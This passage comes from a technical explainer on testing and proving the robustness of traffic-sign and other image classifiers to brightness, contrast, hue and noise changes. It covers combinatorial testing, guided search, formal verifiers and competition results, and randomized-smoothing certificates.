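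The test used only questions that a model answered correctly with no alteration and with each alteration alone. Two models from the Qwen family failed on 26% and 29% of these questions under at least one combination of alterations, even though fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers were wrong. A low average error rate can hide failures spread over many inputs. The models answered some questions correctly under all 25 combinations of the strongest settings, but still failed on 11% and 14% of those under a milder combination.

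Part of this gap may come from how the study defined strength. The choice to brighten or darken the photograph was made separately for each level, so the strongest level might brighten a picture that the next level darkens. A test of the strongest lighting settings needs to include at least the brightest and the darkest.

### Testing conditions in pairs and triples

Combination testing looks for failures that occur only when several conditions coincide. A pairwise test set contains every combination of levels for any two factors at least once. For three conditions that are either present or absent, four tests are enough:

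| Test | Low sun | Dirty windscreen | Shadow on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But no test has all three conditions at once, so these tests would not catch a recogniser that fails only when all three occur together. Covering all combinations of the three conditions would take eight tests.

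The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. For ten factors at 20 levels each, covering every pair takes at least 400 tests, and a standard construction uses 529. Covering every triple takes at least 8,000, and the same kind of construction uses 12,167. At 10,000 images a second, either set would take about a second or less per photograph, while testing all combinations would take 32 years.

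The method relies on each failure depending on only a few factors, as is typical in ordinary software. Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether it also works for three networks that steer a car. They used 19 road images and seven kinds of change, including brightness and contrast, with up to ten values each. For each image, they kept only the values that, applied alone, changed every network's steering angle by no more than 2.5°. They then generated pairwise tests from these values, usually about 120 per image.

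Many of the combined changes moved the steering angle further than that. In one set of 121 tests, one network failed 29 and another failed 95. These failures could have occurred even if the changes don't interact, because each test could apply several changes at once. Seven changes that each move the angle by 1° in the same direction would together exceed the limit.

VeriVis's results for combined changes have a similar weakness. Pei and colleagues found more failures for combined changes than the product of the failure counts for each change alone, and concluded that combining changes creates new failures. But that product is too low a baseline, because it counts only the combinations in which each change causes a failure by itself. MobileNet failed on average at 23 of 200 brightness shifts and about 4 of 9 smoothing sizes, which gives a product of about 86. If a combination failed whenever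 either change caused a failure by itself, around 860 of the 1,800 combinations would fail without any interaction.

A follow-up by the same group, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2021), measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that respond strongly to at least one test. Pairwise tests activated more units than an earlier tool did, but activating more units does not reliably mean finding more failures. The paper left to future work the question of whether pairwise tests find more failures than random ones.

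Wan and Wang's complete set of answers allows a direct comparison of the methods. The table covers the questions with at least one failing combination and shows what percentage of them each method found using 25 combinations per question.

| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 43 | 44 |
| pairwise test set | 53 | 57 |
| strongest settings first | 65 | 68 |
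| order learned from other models' failures | 80 | 80 |

Pairwise tests beat random choice but did worse than starting with the strongest settings. The learned order did best, but it still missed one affected question in five and requires full results from earlier models. The variations combined image and text changes, so the ranking of these methods could differ for traffic signs.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) use test results from combinations of a few changes to predict results for combinations of more. One of their five tasks is the German traffic sign benchmark, with darkening, video encoding errors and blur, each at six levels including zero. This gives 216 combinations, or 2.7 million images for the whole test set. They ran the 91 combinations that involve at most two of the changes and trained a simple statistical model to predict the classifier's accuracy on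 the other 125, which involve all three.

If the changes act independently, multiplying their separate survival rates gives the combined rate. For example, if 90%, 80% and 70% of images survive three changes separately, about 50% should survive all three together. The statistical model also learns departures from this rule. Across the five tasks, its error for large groups of combinations was below 7%, but it reached 11 percentage points where all three changes were severe. For the same number of tests, the model predicted better when it was trained on small combinations first than when it was trained on a random selection.

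This method estimates average accuracy, so it can't be used to predict which stop sign will be misread, or whether any will be. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when three changes interact in a way that tests of pairs don't reveal, and they suggest running some three-way tests where engineers suspect this.

### Searching for failures

A guided search uses each result to choose the next test. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 3 for "stop" and 1 for "yield", a margin of 2. If slight darkening reduces the margin to 1.5 and slight brightening raises it to 2.2, the search continues towards darker images. When the margin falls below zero, the classifier has misread the image. Genetic algorithms similarly test many settings at once, then mix the most harmful ones to produce new candidates.

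Choosing what the search should maximise or minimise is difficult. *DeepTest* (2017), an early tool for steering networks, searches for combinations of changes that increase neuron coverage. Later tools usually aim more directly at wrong answers, and several recent experiments found that they beat random testing:

- In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), guided search reached average failure rates of 26.3% and 23.3% on two detection models, compared with 9.9% and 6.4% for random search.
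- In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), the failure rate was up to ten times that of random testing. The size of the advantage depended on how different an answer had to be before it counted as wrong, which is less of a problem for traffic signs because each has one correct name.
- *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) also found more failures with guided search, but used different search goals for its two models because they produce different kinds of output.

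Random sampling outperformed a guided search in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020). The guided search needed far fewer images to find 1,000 failures, but it measured the classifier's uncertainty on every image, which took much more computation than checking the answer. It also produced fewer valid images, because searching for uncertainty led towards unrealistic ones. A search over lighting can likewise drift towards images so dark or washed out that a wrong answer is no longer a fault, so engineers need to set the permitted lighting range before the search starts.

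A search that follows the slope of the margin can also miss failures, because if the margin shrinks as an image gets darker and then grows again, the search may settle at the lowest nearby point and miss a misreading on the bright side. Pei and colleagues compared VeriVis with a search of this type on brightness shifts, and VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failures. That ratio exaggerates the practical difference because it counts failing settings rather than failing photographs, and one failing setting is enough to show that a photograph is not robust. But when the search finds no failing setting, engineers still don't know whether the photograph is robust. With 200 brightness shifts, they can find out in seconds by trying them all, but trying every combination of ten factors is impossible.

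## Proving that no setting in a range changes the answer

Formal verification can rule out failures that a search might miss, because it uses the network's weights to check every value in a range at once. Outsiders usually don't have access to a commercial recogniser's weights, so they can test it but can't verify it.

### The query and its outcomes

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set P of permitted inputs and a set Q of unwanted outputs, and searches for an input in P whose output is in Q. For a photograph of a stop sign, P could contain every copy with a brightness shift between −0.1 and 0.1, and Q could contain every output in which another class scores at least as high as "stop".

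If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the network is locally robust at this photograph for the whole range. Research papers call this result UNSAT (unsatisfiable). If the verifier finds such an input, it returns the input as a counterexample (SAT), which anyone can check by running the network. If the verifier runs out of time or memory first, the network may or may not be robust at this photograph.

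### Two pixels and one brightness shift

Suppose a tiny recogniser compares a letter pixel of 0.8 with a background pixel of 0.3, and reads the sign correctly if their difference exceeds 0.4. The margin, which is the difference minus 0.4, starts at 0.1. The brightness may shift by up to 0.1 in either direction.

The simplest method bounds each pixel separately. The letter pixel lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the background pixel between 0.2 and 0.4, so their difference lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the margin between −0.1 and 0.3. These bounds don't prove that the answer stays the same, because they allow a negative margin. But the worst case combines a darker letter with a brighter background, which no brightness shift can produce.

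A better method keeps the shift as one shared variable b. The margin is then (0.8 + b) − (0.3 + b) − 0.4. The shift cancels, leaving a margin of 0.1 for every b, so the recogniser's answer stays the same across the whole range.

A contrast change with factor c multiplies the difference by c, regardless of which middle value is held fixed. A difference of 0.5 becomes 0.5c, which exceeds 0.4 as long as c is above 0.8. A verifier would prove that no c from 0.85 to 1.15 changes the answer, and it would find a counterexample in the range from 0.75 to 1.25.

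### Bound propagation and case splitting

In a real network, the shift passes through many ReLU units before it reaches the scores. A unit whose input is positive over the whole range outputs that input unchanged, and a unit whose input is always negative outputs 0. The only difficult units are those whose input can be either positive or negative within the range, because the slope of their output changes when the input crosses zero.

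Bound propagation encloses each bend between two straight lines. If the input z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the upper line rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line passes through zero and can have any slope from 0 to 1. The verifier writes both lines in terms of b and carries them through the next layer, so shifts can still cancel in later layers.

For example, suppose a network's margin for "stop" is 0.03 + h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(b), h₂ = ReLU(b − 0.05), and b runs from −0.1 to 0.1. The table gives the lowest margin each method can guarantee.

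| Method | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|
| a separate range for each unit | −0.07 |
| straight lines in b | −0.02 |
| straight lines, after splitting at b = 0 | 0.03 |

If h₁ and h₂ are bounded by separate ranges, h₁ could be 0 while h₂ is 0.05, which gives a lower bound of −0.07. If they are bounded by straight lines in b instead, h₁ is at least b/2 and h₂ is at most 0.25(b + 0.1). The terms in b cancel, leaving a lower bound of −0.02. This is closer to the true minimum, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove that the answer stays the same.

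Case splitting removes the remaining slack. If b is at most 0, both units output 0 and the margin is 0.03. If b is at least 0, h₁ equals b exactly and the upper line for h₂ is now b/2. The margin is then at least 0.03 + b − b = 0.03. The two cases cover the whole range, so the property holds.

Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting 20 difficult units could produce about a million. Verifiers therefore discard a case as soon as its guaranteed margin is positive and split only the others. This procedure is called branch and bound. Verifiers also adjust the slopes of the lower lines to make the bounds as tight as possible.

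Lighting changes are easier to verify by splitting the range into pieces, because few numbers vary. A verifier can cut the range of b into 100 pieces and check each one, which takes about 100 times as long as a single check. But if every pixel of a 32 × 32 grey image can vary independently, even halving each pixel's range produces 2^1024 pieces.

### The Airbus taxiing study

Elboher and colleagues applied this approach to a prototype that could help pilots notice objects while taxiing. Airbus had filmed the images on 400 flights. The classifier has about 8,000 ReLU units and sorts greyscale images, reduced from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels, into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. They used Marabou, a general-purpose verifier that accepts limits on a network's inputs but has no built-in representation of brightness.

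The researchers therefore added a layer in front of the network. For brightness, this layer has one input for b and one for each pixel of the original image. It adds b to every pixel and passes the results to the network. The pixel inputs are normally fixed, but if each is allowed to vary a little, the same query also covers noise.

For contrast, the only input is the factor c, and the layer computes m + c(x − m) for each pixel x. The layer's weights depend on the image, so every image needs its own extended network. Noise can't be added in the same way, because the query would contain a product of two unknowns, and most verifiers handle only linear expressions.

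Testing every range separately would have taken too many queries, so the researchers used the answer for one range to settle others. A proof for shifts up to 0.3 also covers shifts up to 0.2, and a counterexample at 0.2 also refutes robustness up to 0.3. For contrast, the researchers first tested changes of up to 50%. If they got a proof, they tested up to 70% next, and if they got a counterexample, they tested up to 20%. They needed 3,915 queries instead of 10,305.

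Six brightness limits and five noise limits form a grid. The search starts at the lowest brightness limit and the highest noise limit. It moves to the next lower noise limit after a counterexample and to the next higher brightness limit after a proof. This path follows the border between proofs and counterexamples, and the researchers inferred 59% of the results without running the verifier.

The analysis of the brightness and noise grid had a time limit of 80 hours per image. It exceeded that limit for 48 of the 1,145 correctly classified images, leaving results for 1,097. The contrast results cover all 1,145.

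| Permitted change | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrast, up to 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| contrast, up to 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| contrast, up to 90% | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| noise, up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| noise, up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| brightness up to 0.1 with noise up to 0.05 | 194 | 371 | 532 |

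The 235 proofs at a noise level of 0.05 are weak evidence that the classifier is more sensitive to noise than to lighting changes, because almost half of the queries at that level ended without a result. The true number of robust images could be as low as 235 or as high as 772. The counterexamples are better evidence, because noise of 0.05 changed the classifier's answer for at least 325 images, while brightness shifts ten times as large changed it for 139.

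The missing 48 images matter less, because even if the classifier failed on all of them, the share of images on which it withstands brightness shifts of 0.5 would only fall from 87% to 84%.

For brightness alone, a proof may not be worth the effort. The successful proofs took an average of 70 to 84 seconds, depending on the range. Running a network this small on all 511 whole-number shifts of an 8-bit image would take a fraction of a second and show whether any of them changes the answer for the recorded image. Proof becomes more useful when several parameters vary together, or when the change happens before the camera rounds the pixel values.

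### Adding clipping

The Airbus brightness formula does not include clipping, so it can hide failures caused by overexposure. In the two-pixel example, the formula gives a margin of 0.1 at every shift. With clipping, a shift of 0.3 produces values of 1.0 and 0.6, which differ by only 0.4, and the recogniser fails. At a shift of 0.5, the values are 1.0 and 0.8, and the difference falls to 0.2.

The omission affects both the proofs and the counterexamples. A proof for shifts up to 0.5 covers images with values as high as 1.5 instead of the clipped images that a camera would record. Some of the 139 counterexamples may contain pixel values that no camera can produce. The results for shifts up to 0.1 are more reliable, because clipping would affect only pixels within 0.1 of black or white.

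Clipping is easy to add, because two ReLUs can express it:

clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1)

Clipping turns a value of 1.1 into 1.1 − 0.1 = 1, leaves 0.6 unchanged, and turns −0.2 into 0. Clipping a 32 × 32 grey image this way adds 2,048 units, two per pixel, but only pixels that can reach black or white within the permitted range create new cases. A pixel at 0.5 creates no new cases for any shift smaller than 0.5.

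### Hue, saturation and lightness as ReLU layers

Mohapatra and colleagues use this clipping formula in Semantify-NN, a set of layers that engineers can put in front of a classifier before running an ordinary verifier. One layer multiplies each pixel by 1 + ε_c, adds ε_b and clips the result. Because the original pixel is constant, the expression before clipping is linear in both parameters. One query can therefore cover brightness and contrast together. Elboher and colleagues leave that combination to future work.

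The hue layer relies on the fact that each colour channel rises and falls in straight segments as the hue turns. On a scale where the full circle is 6 and red is 0, the pattern for the red channel is

φ(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

As the hue h increases, the red channel's pattern stays at 1 until h = 1 (yellow), falls to 0 at h = 2 (green), stays there until h = 4 (blue) and rises back to 1 at h = 5. The green and blue channels have similar patterns. The layer multiplies each pattern by the difference between the pixel's largest and smallest channel values, then adds the smallest value. For the red background (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), this difference is 0.6. Turning the hue by 30°, or 0.5 on this scale, gives patterns of 1, 0.5 and 0, which produce the orange (0.8, 0.5, 0.2).

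The formulas hold for hues from 0 to 6, and red, the color of stop signs, lies where the two ends of this scale meet. A hue range that extends to both sides of red must therefore be split into two queries, one starting at 0 and the other ending at 6.

The saturation layer needs ReLUs only to clip the new saturation. The lightness layer moves the lightness l towards white or black and shrinks the differences between channels when l is near either extreme, using the factor 1 − |2l − 1|. The graph of this factor is tent-shaped, which ReLUs can also represent.

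The table shows the average ranges that Mohapatra and colleagues certified for a small classifier of German traffic signs, with four layers of 256 units and an accuracy of 94% to 95%. The last column gives the average change at which a grid search found a failure.

| Change | Converted to a noise limit | With the new layer | New layer and split range | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hue | 0.9° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
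| saturation | 0.0095 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| lightness | 0.0025 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The proven ranges extend almost to the first known failures. For hue, only about 4° remain undecided on average. However, each proof considers only one randomly chosen wrong class, so the ranges that hold against all 42 wrong classes are probably smaller.

A theorem in the same paper shows why splitting the range matters. If a verifier based on straight lines proves a set of images safe in one pass, the proof also covers every weighted average of those images. Turning the hue of the red background by 180° gives the cyan (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), and the average of the two colours is grey, which a hue change alone never produces. A single pass over that range would therefore have to prove that the classifier also reads a grey sign correctly. Over shorter ranges, the averages stay close to colours that a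 hue change can produce.

Training the sign classifier on altered images made its certified ranges only 4% to 9% larger. The gain may have been small partly because the ranges were already large.

### Haze, contrast and blur in DeepCert

Paterson and colleagues built DeepCert to compare classifiers under haze, contrast changes and blur. It can search for the smallest strength that causes an error, either by running the network on altered images or by calling the verifier Marabou. They tested all three changes but formally verified only haze.

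Of haze, contrast and blur, haze is the easiest to verify, because each pixel is a linear function of the haze density. The contrast formula isn't linear in the strength ε, because it divides by 1 − ε, but it would be linear in the factor c = 1/(1 − ε). Two ReLUs per pixel value would reproduce the clipping. Blur is harder, because the filter's weights follow a curve that changes shape with the strength, and a verifier would also have to enclose those curves between straight lines.

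The tests covered six speed-sign classifiers with accuracies from 82% to 99%. The most accurate one also performed best in light and moderate haze, but the next best did better once the haze density reached about 0.7. That second classifier also did better under contrast changes. Another classifier performed fairly well in haze but poorly under contrast changes. A proof about haze is therefore little evidence of how the same classifier performs under contrast changes.

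For the formal checks, Paterson and colleagues took 30 correctly read images of one speed limit and the two smallest classifiers. Testing and proof gave the same limit for every image. They then repeated the comparison with 30 images of vehicles and animals and two other small classifiers. Here they found one image, of a truck, for which the two methods disagreed:

| Haze density | Answer |
|---|---|
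| 0.05 | truck |
| 0.072 | car |
| 0.15 | car |
| 0.2 | truck |
| 0.365 | bird |

The test search halves the remaining interval at each step. It found an error at 0.5 and a correct answer at 0.25, so it continued between those two densities and reported 0.365 as the limit. It then tested no density below 0.25, so it missed the classifier's error at 0.072.

The Airbus search also takes large steps, but it can't miss a failure in this way, because each query covers a whole range, such as all contrast changes up to 50%. Each DeepCert test covers only a single density.

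### Which networks are now within reach

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Thirteen tools took part. The organisers ran them on rented computers of equal cost, mostly with a graphics processor, and set a time limit for each query. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

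α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, won the 2026 competition, answering 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part. It had also won the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

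The table gives the winner's results on some of the image networks.

| Network | Weights | What may vary | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | five numbers, including distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| classifier for small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | every pixel | 139 | 38 | 23 |
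| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| traffic-sign detector (CCTSDB-YOLO) | 0.1 million | two numbers | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| vision transformers | about 0.07 million | every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |

No tool proved any of the 45 queries about German traffic signs, and in 36 of them the network does fail within the permitted noise. The queries concern noise, not lighting, and cover three images for each of three networks at five noise levels from 1 to 15, apparently on the 0–255 scale. These networks are unusual, so the results don't show that sign recognition is unusually hard to verify. To save memory and energy, their designers restricted most of the weights, and the outputs of many units, to −1 or 1. A tiny change can then make a unit with an input near zero jump from −1 to 1, and straight lines enclose such a jump very loosely.

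Four tools answered all 39 queries about the traffic-sign detector. Each query varies two numbers, but the competition report doesn't explain what they control. A query about brightness and contrast also varies just two numbers, so the result is encouraging for lighting. The competition's winner proved 66 of 72 queries about another detector, a simplified version of YOLO for images of 52 × 52 pixels. Each proof shows that at least one box still names the same object under any permitted noise.

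The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every query about VGG-16, but more than a third of the queries about transformers with roughly 2,000 times fewer weights remained open. Transformers contain functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Difficulty also depends heavily on the size of the permitted change, which the description of the VGG-16 queries doesn't give. So the eighteen proofs show that verification is possible on a network this large, but not that it can cover useful lighting ranges.

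Verifiers can also handle learned changes. One benchmark puts a generative network in front of a digit classifier, so each query covers a range of learned distortions, in this case slanted digits. The winning verifier answered all 72 queries. The same construction could cover a learned lighting change, such as the one Robey and colleagues used for training, if the generative network is small enough.

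It is realistic to verify networks with a few million weights and small input images when the lighting query has one or two parameters. Verifiers have also succeeded on networks with tens of millions of weights when only a few numbers varied, but not on every query. Large detectors that search a full camera frame are still much harder to verify, and certificates from random sampling may be more practical for them.

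Designers can train networks to make proofs easier, but the networks lose some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list six networks trained this way. The best of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly and provably withstood noise of 2/255 on 66.0%. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly but provably withstood the same noise on only 60.3%. For the wider version, the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

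### What a proof leaves out

A proof of local robustness covers only one image and doesn't show that the original answer was right. The Airbus classifier misclassified 197 of the 1,342 test images before their contrast was changed. If those count as failures, it classified 839 images, or 63%, correctly over the full range of contrast changes up to 50%.

The proof covers only the lighting changes that the formula models. In the Airbus study, the brightness shift acts on the 32 × 32 image, whereas real light acts before the software shrinks the picture. Suppose two neighbouring pixels of 0.9 and 0.5 merge into their average, 0.7. A shift of 0.2 before merging gives 1.0 and 0.7, which average 0.85, because the brighter pixel clips at 1.0. The same shift after merging gives 0.9. Adding a clipping layer to the small image wouldn't correct this, so the encoding has to include the shrinking step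 as well.

A proof about exact contrast changes may not cover a camera's images, because the camera rounds each pixel to the nearest of 256 levels. Rounding changes a pixel by up to 0.002, which is about the size of the smallest noise that changed an answer in DeepCert. Allowing for a small amount of noise on every pixel extends the proof to cover rounding but makes the query harder.

Mistakes in the encoding can also go unnoticed. As printed, the ReLU version of Semantify-NN's tent-shaped lightness factor gives 0 at medium lightness, where the correct value is 1. The program may be right, but a verifier would accept the incorrect formula too and prove a statement about the wrong images. Engineers can catch such errors by running the added layer on a few known colours and checking the output.

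Rounding error can undermine a proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. This hardly matters if the guaranteed margin is 0.1, but if it is 0.000001, the network in the car may give a different answer from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the border that different programs give different results for them. The problem grows if engineers compress the weights to fit a car's computer, because this produces a different network that needs its own proof.

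Verifiers also contain bugs. The 2026 competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner. A newcomer, Agate, had 955, partly because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. These counts include only the errors that the organisers could detect. The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the right answer.

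On the vision transformer benchmark, for example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than the overall winner, and received full points because nobody produced a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also gave 10 wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

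Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network once. To check a proof independently, they need the verifier to record its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. Elboher and colleagues plan to use a version of Marabou that does this, and the competition's organisers want to require such records eventually. Until then, engineers can run two unrelated verifiers on the same query and search for counterexamples inside the range that both report as proved.

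## Guarantees for a classifier that votes over randomly altered copies

When a network is too large for a verifier, engineers can get a guarantee by using randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, alters each at random, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a moderate change in the light can't change the result. A short calculation using only the classifier's answers, not its weights, shows how large a change is safe.

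### How far the light can change

Suppose the software changes the brightness of each copy of a stop sign photograph by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The classifier labels at least a share p_A of the copies "stop" and at most a share p_B "yield", the second most common label.

If a brighter scene raises every pixel of the photograph by b, each copy's total shift is b plus its random shift. The total shifts therefore follow the same bell curve as before, moved by b. This changes how often each total shift occurs, but not the classifier's answer at that shift.

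The engineers don't know at which shifts the classifier answers "stop", so they assume the worst arrangement. Moving the curve upwards makes low shifts rarer, so "stop" loses most if all its votes came from the lowest shifts. Its share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − b/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. "Yield" gains most if its votes came from the highest shifts, and its share then rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + b/σ). "Stop" stays ahead as long as b is smaller than the radius:

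radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The same radius applies to darkening. With σ = 0.3, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.15 × (1.645 + 1.645), or about 0.49.

| Brightness shift | "Stop" gets at least | "Yield" gets at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| 0.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 0.49 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.5 | 49.1% | 50.9% |

*GSmooth* (2022) derives a radius of this kind for any change whose amounts simply add up, including blur and sideways movement.

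### Bounding the votes from a sample

Engineers can't run the classifier on every possible copy, so they estimate p_A from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. Suppose the classifier answers "stop" for all 688 copies in a sample. If the true share of "stop" were below 0.99, the probability of this result would be less than 0.99⁶⁸⁸, which is just under 0.001. Engineers can therefore be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99. The other answers then share at most 0.01, and with σ = 0.3 the radius is 0.70.

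The radius grows slowly with the number of votes. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.14, so about 145 times as many votes increase the radius by about 60%.

The 99.9% confidence level applies to each image separately. If engineers certified all 12,630 test images of the German benchmark this way, up to 13 certificates on average could rest on an overestimated p_A.

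The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, whereas a car can classify only a small number. At a shift of 0.4 in the table, "stop" may have only 62% of the ideal vote. A vote over 50 copies would then fail to give "stop" a majority about 5% of the time.

### Changes that combine neatly

The radius formula works because two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) extend the method in *TSS* to other changes with this kind of property, which they call resolvable changes. TSS stands for transformation-specific smoothing. The smoothing is transformation-specific because the random changes are of the same type as the change to certify.

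| Change | Applied twice, it equals one change of |
|---|---|
| brightness shifts b₁ and b₂ | b₁ + b₂ |
| exposure changes of s₁ and s₂ stops | s₁ + s₂ stops |
| contrast factors c₁ and c₂, same middle value | c₁ × c₂ |
| gamma exponents g₁ and g₂ | g₁ × g₂ |
| Gaussian blurs with squared radii r₁ and r₂ | r₁ + r₂ |

When the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the radius formula applies to the logarithms. For exposure, a spread of one stop and the vote shares from the example would give a certified range of 1.6 stops in either direction.

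Rotating a picture by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30°, because the software interpolates between pixels each time. Li and colleagues handle rotation by certifying many closely spaced angles against pixel noise and proving that the images at angles in between differ from the certified ones by less than that noise.

### A rectangle of brightness and contrast values

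Brightness and contrast changes together are resolvable, but their parameters don't simply add. Li and colleagues write the combined change as e^k × (x + b), where e^k is the contrast factor. If the light has already changed the contrast by a factor of e^k, a random brightness shift added afterwards has the same effect as a shift e^(−k) times as large in the original photograph. The spread of the brightness shifts therefore changes from τ to e^(−k)τ.

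The certificate accounts for this in two steps. The first step converts p_A, measured with the original spread, into a lower bound p̃_A for the new spread. The second step applies the radius argument in two dimensions. If σ is the spread of k, and the other answers together get at most 1 − p̃_A, the majority can't change as long as

√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃_A)

This inequality covers one pair of values, but a requirement usually covers a whole rectangle, such as every contrast factor from 1/1.4 to 1.4 with every brightness shift from −0.4 to 0.4. Li and colleagues replace e^(−k) with 1 whenever it is larger than 1, which makes the condition slightly stricter. The left side then grows with the size of either change, and the right side shrinks as the contrast moves further from normal, so the condition is hardest to meet at the corners of the rectangle. Brightening and darkening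 by the same amount give the same left side, so checking two corners, one at each end of the contrast range, is enough to cover the whole rectangle.

The table checks both corners for σ = τ = 0.4.

| Corner | Left side | Limit if p_A = 0.99 | Limit if p_A = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrast × 1.4, shift 0.4 | 1.63 | 2.20 | 1.73 |
| contrast ÷ 1.4, shift 0.4 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 1.17 |

At p_A = 0.99 both corners pass, so the certificate covers the whole rectangle. At p_A = 0.97 the low-contrast corner fails. Checking the corners requires no additional runs of the classifier.

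### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the voting classifier both classifies correctly and certifies over the whole range. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on randomly altered images, then measured certified accuracy on 500 images from each of three collections, with 100,000 votes per image and 99.9% confidence.

| Change | Images | Range | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Seconds per image |
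|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brightness | handwritten digits | ±50% | 98.2 | 98.2 | 2 |
| brightness | CIFAR-10 | ±40% | 87.8 | 87.0 | 4 |
| brightness | ImageNet | ±40% | 72.2 | 70.0 | 45 |
| brightness and contrast | handwritten digits | ±50% | 98.0 | 97.6 | 10 |
| brightness and contrast | CIFAR-10 | ±40% | 86.8 | 82.4 | 45 |
| brightness and contrast | ImageNet | ±40% | 72.2 | 61.4 | 326 |
| also blur and movement | ImageNet | ±20% | 61.6 | 32.8 | 238 |

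None of these collections tests whether a classifier can tell traffic signs apart, but the ImageNet results are encouraging because those photographs are larger and more varied than cropped signs. The ImageNet figures are based on only 500 images, so their margin of error is about four percentage points.

Li and colleagues also searched for settings that would make the classifiers fail. Under brightness and contrast changes, the ImageNet voting classifier still classified 68.4% of the images correctly, so its true robustness score lies between 61.4% and 68.4%. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 74.4% on unaltered images to 0%.

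The voting itself probably contributed little to that difference. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) compared classifiers under gamma changes on CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on altered images was almost as robust without voting as with it. Voting made it possible to certify the robustness that the classifier had gained from training.

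On ImageNet, raising the spread of the random changes from 0.3 to 0.5 increased certified accuracy for contrast from 58.4% to 65.0% but lowered it for brightness from 70.2% to 67.6%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about four points in both cases.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the separate formula for each combination of changes with a numerical bound on how fast the vote shares can change as the lighting parameters change. With 1,000 votes per image, the method certified 62% of 500 ImageNet photographs for brightness shifts up to 0.4 combined with contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4, compared with a reported 59% for TSS and 62% for *GSmooth*. The gain over TSS was much larger for brightness combined with sideways movement, where the method certified 46% and TSS 2%. It also certified 66% for gamma exponents from 0.5 to 1 and 66% for exponents from 1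 to 2.

Certifying a photograph against changes in brightness and contrast took about three seconds. The stated confidence of 99.9% accounts only for error from sampling the votes. It does not include the error in the numerical bound, which Korzh and colleagues examine and consider small.

### Clipping and rounding

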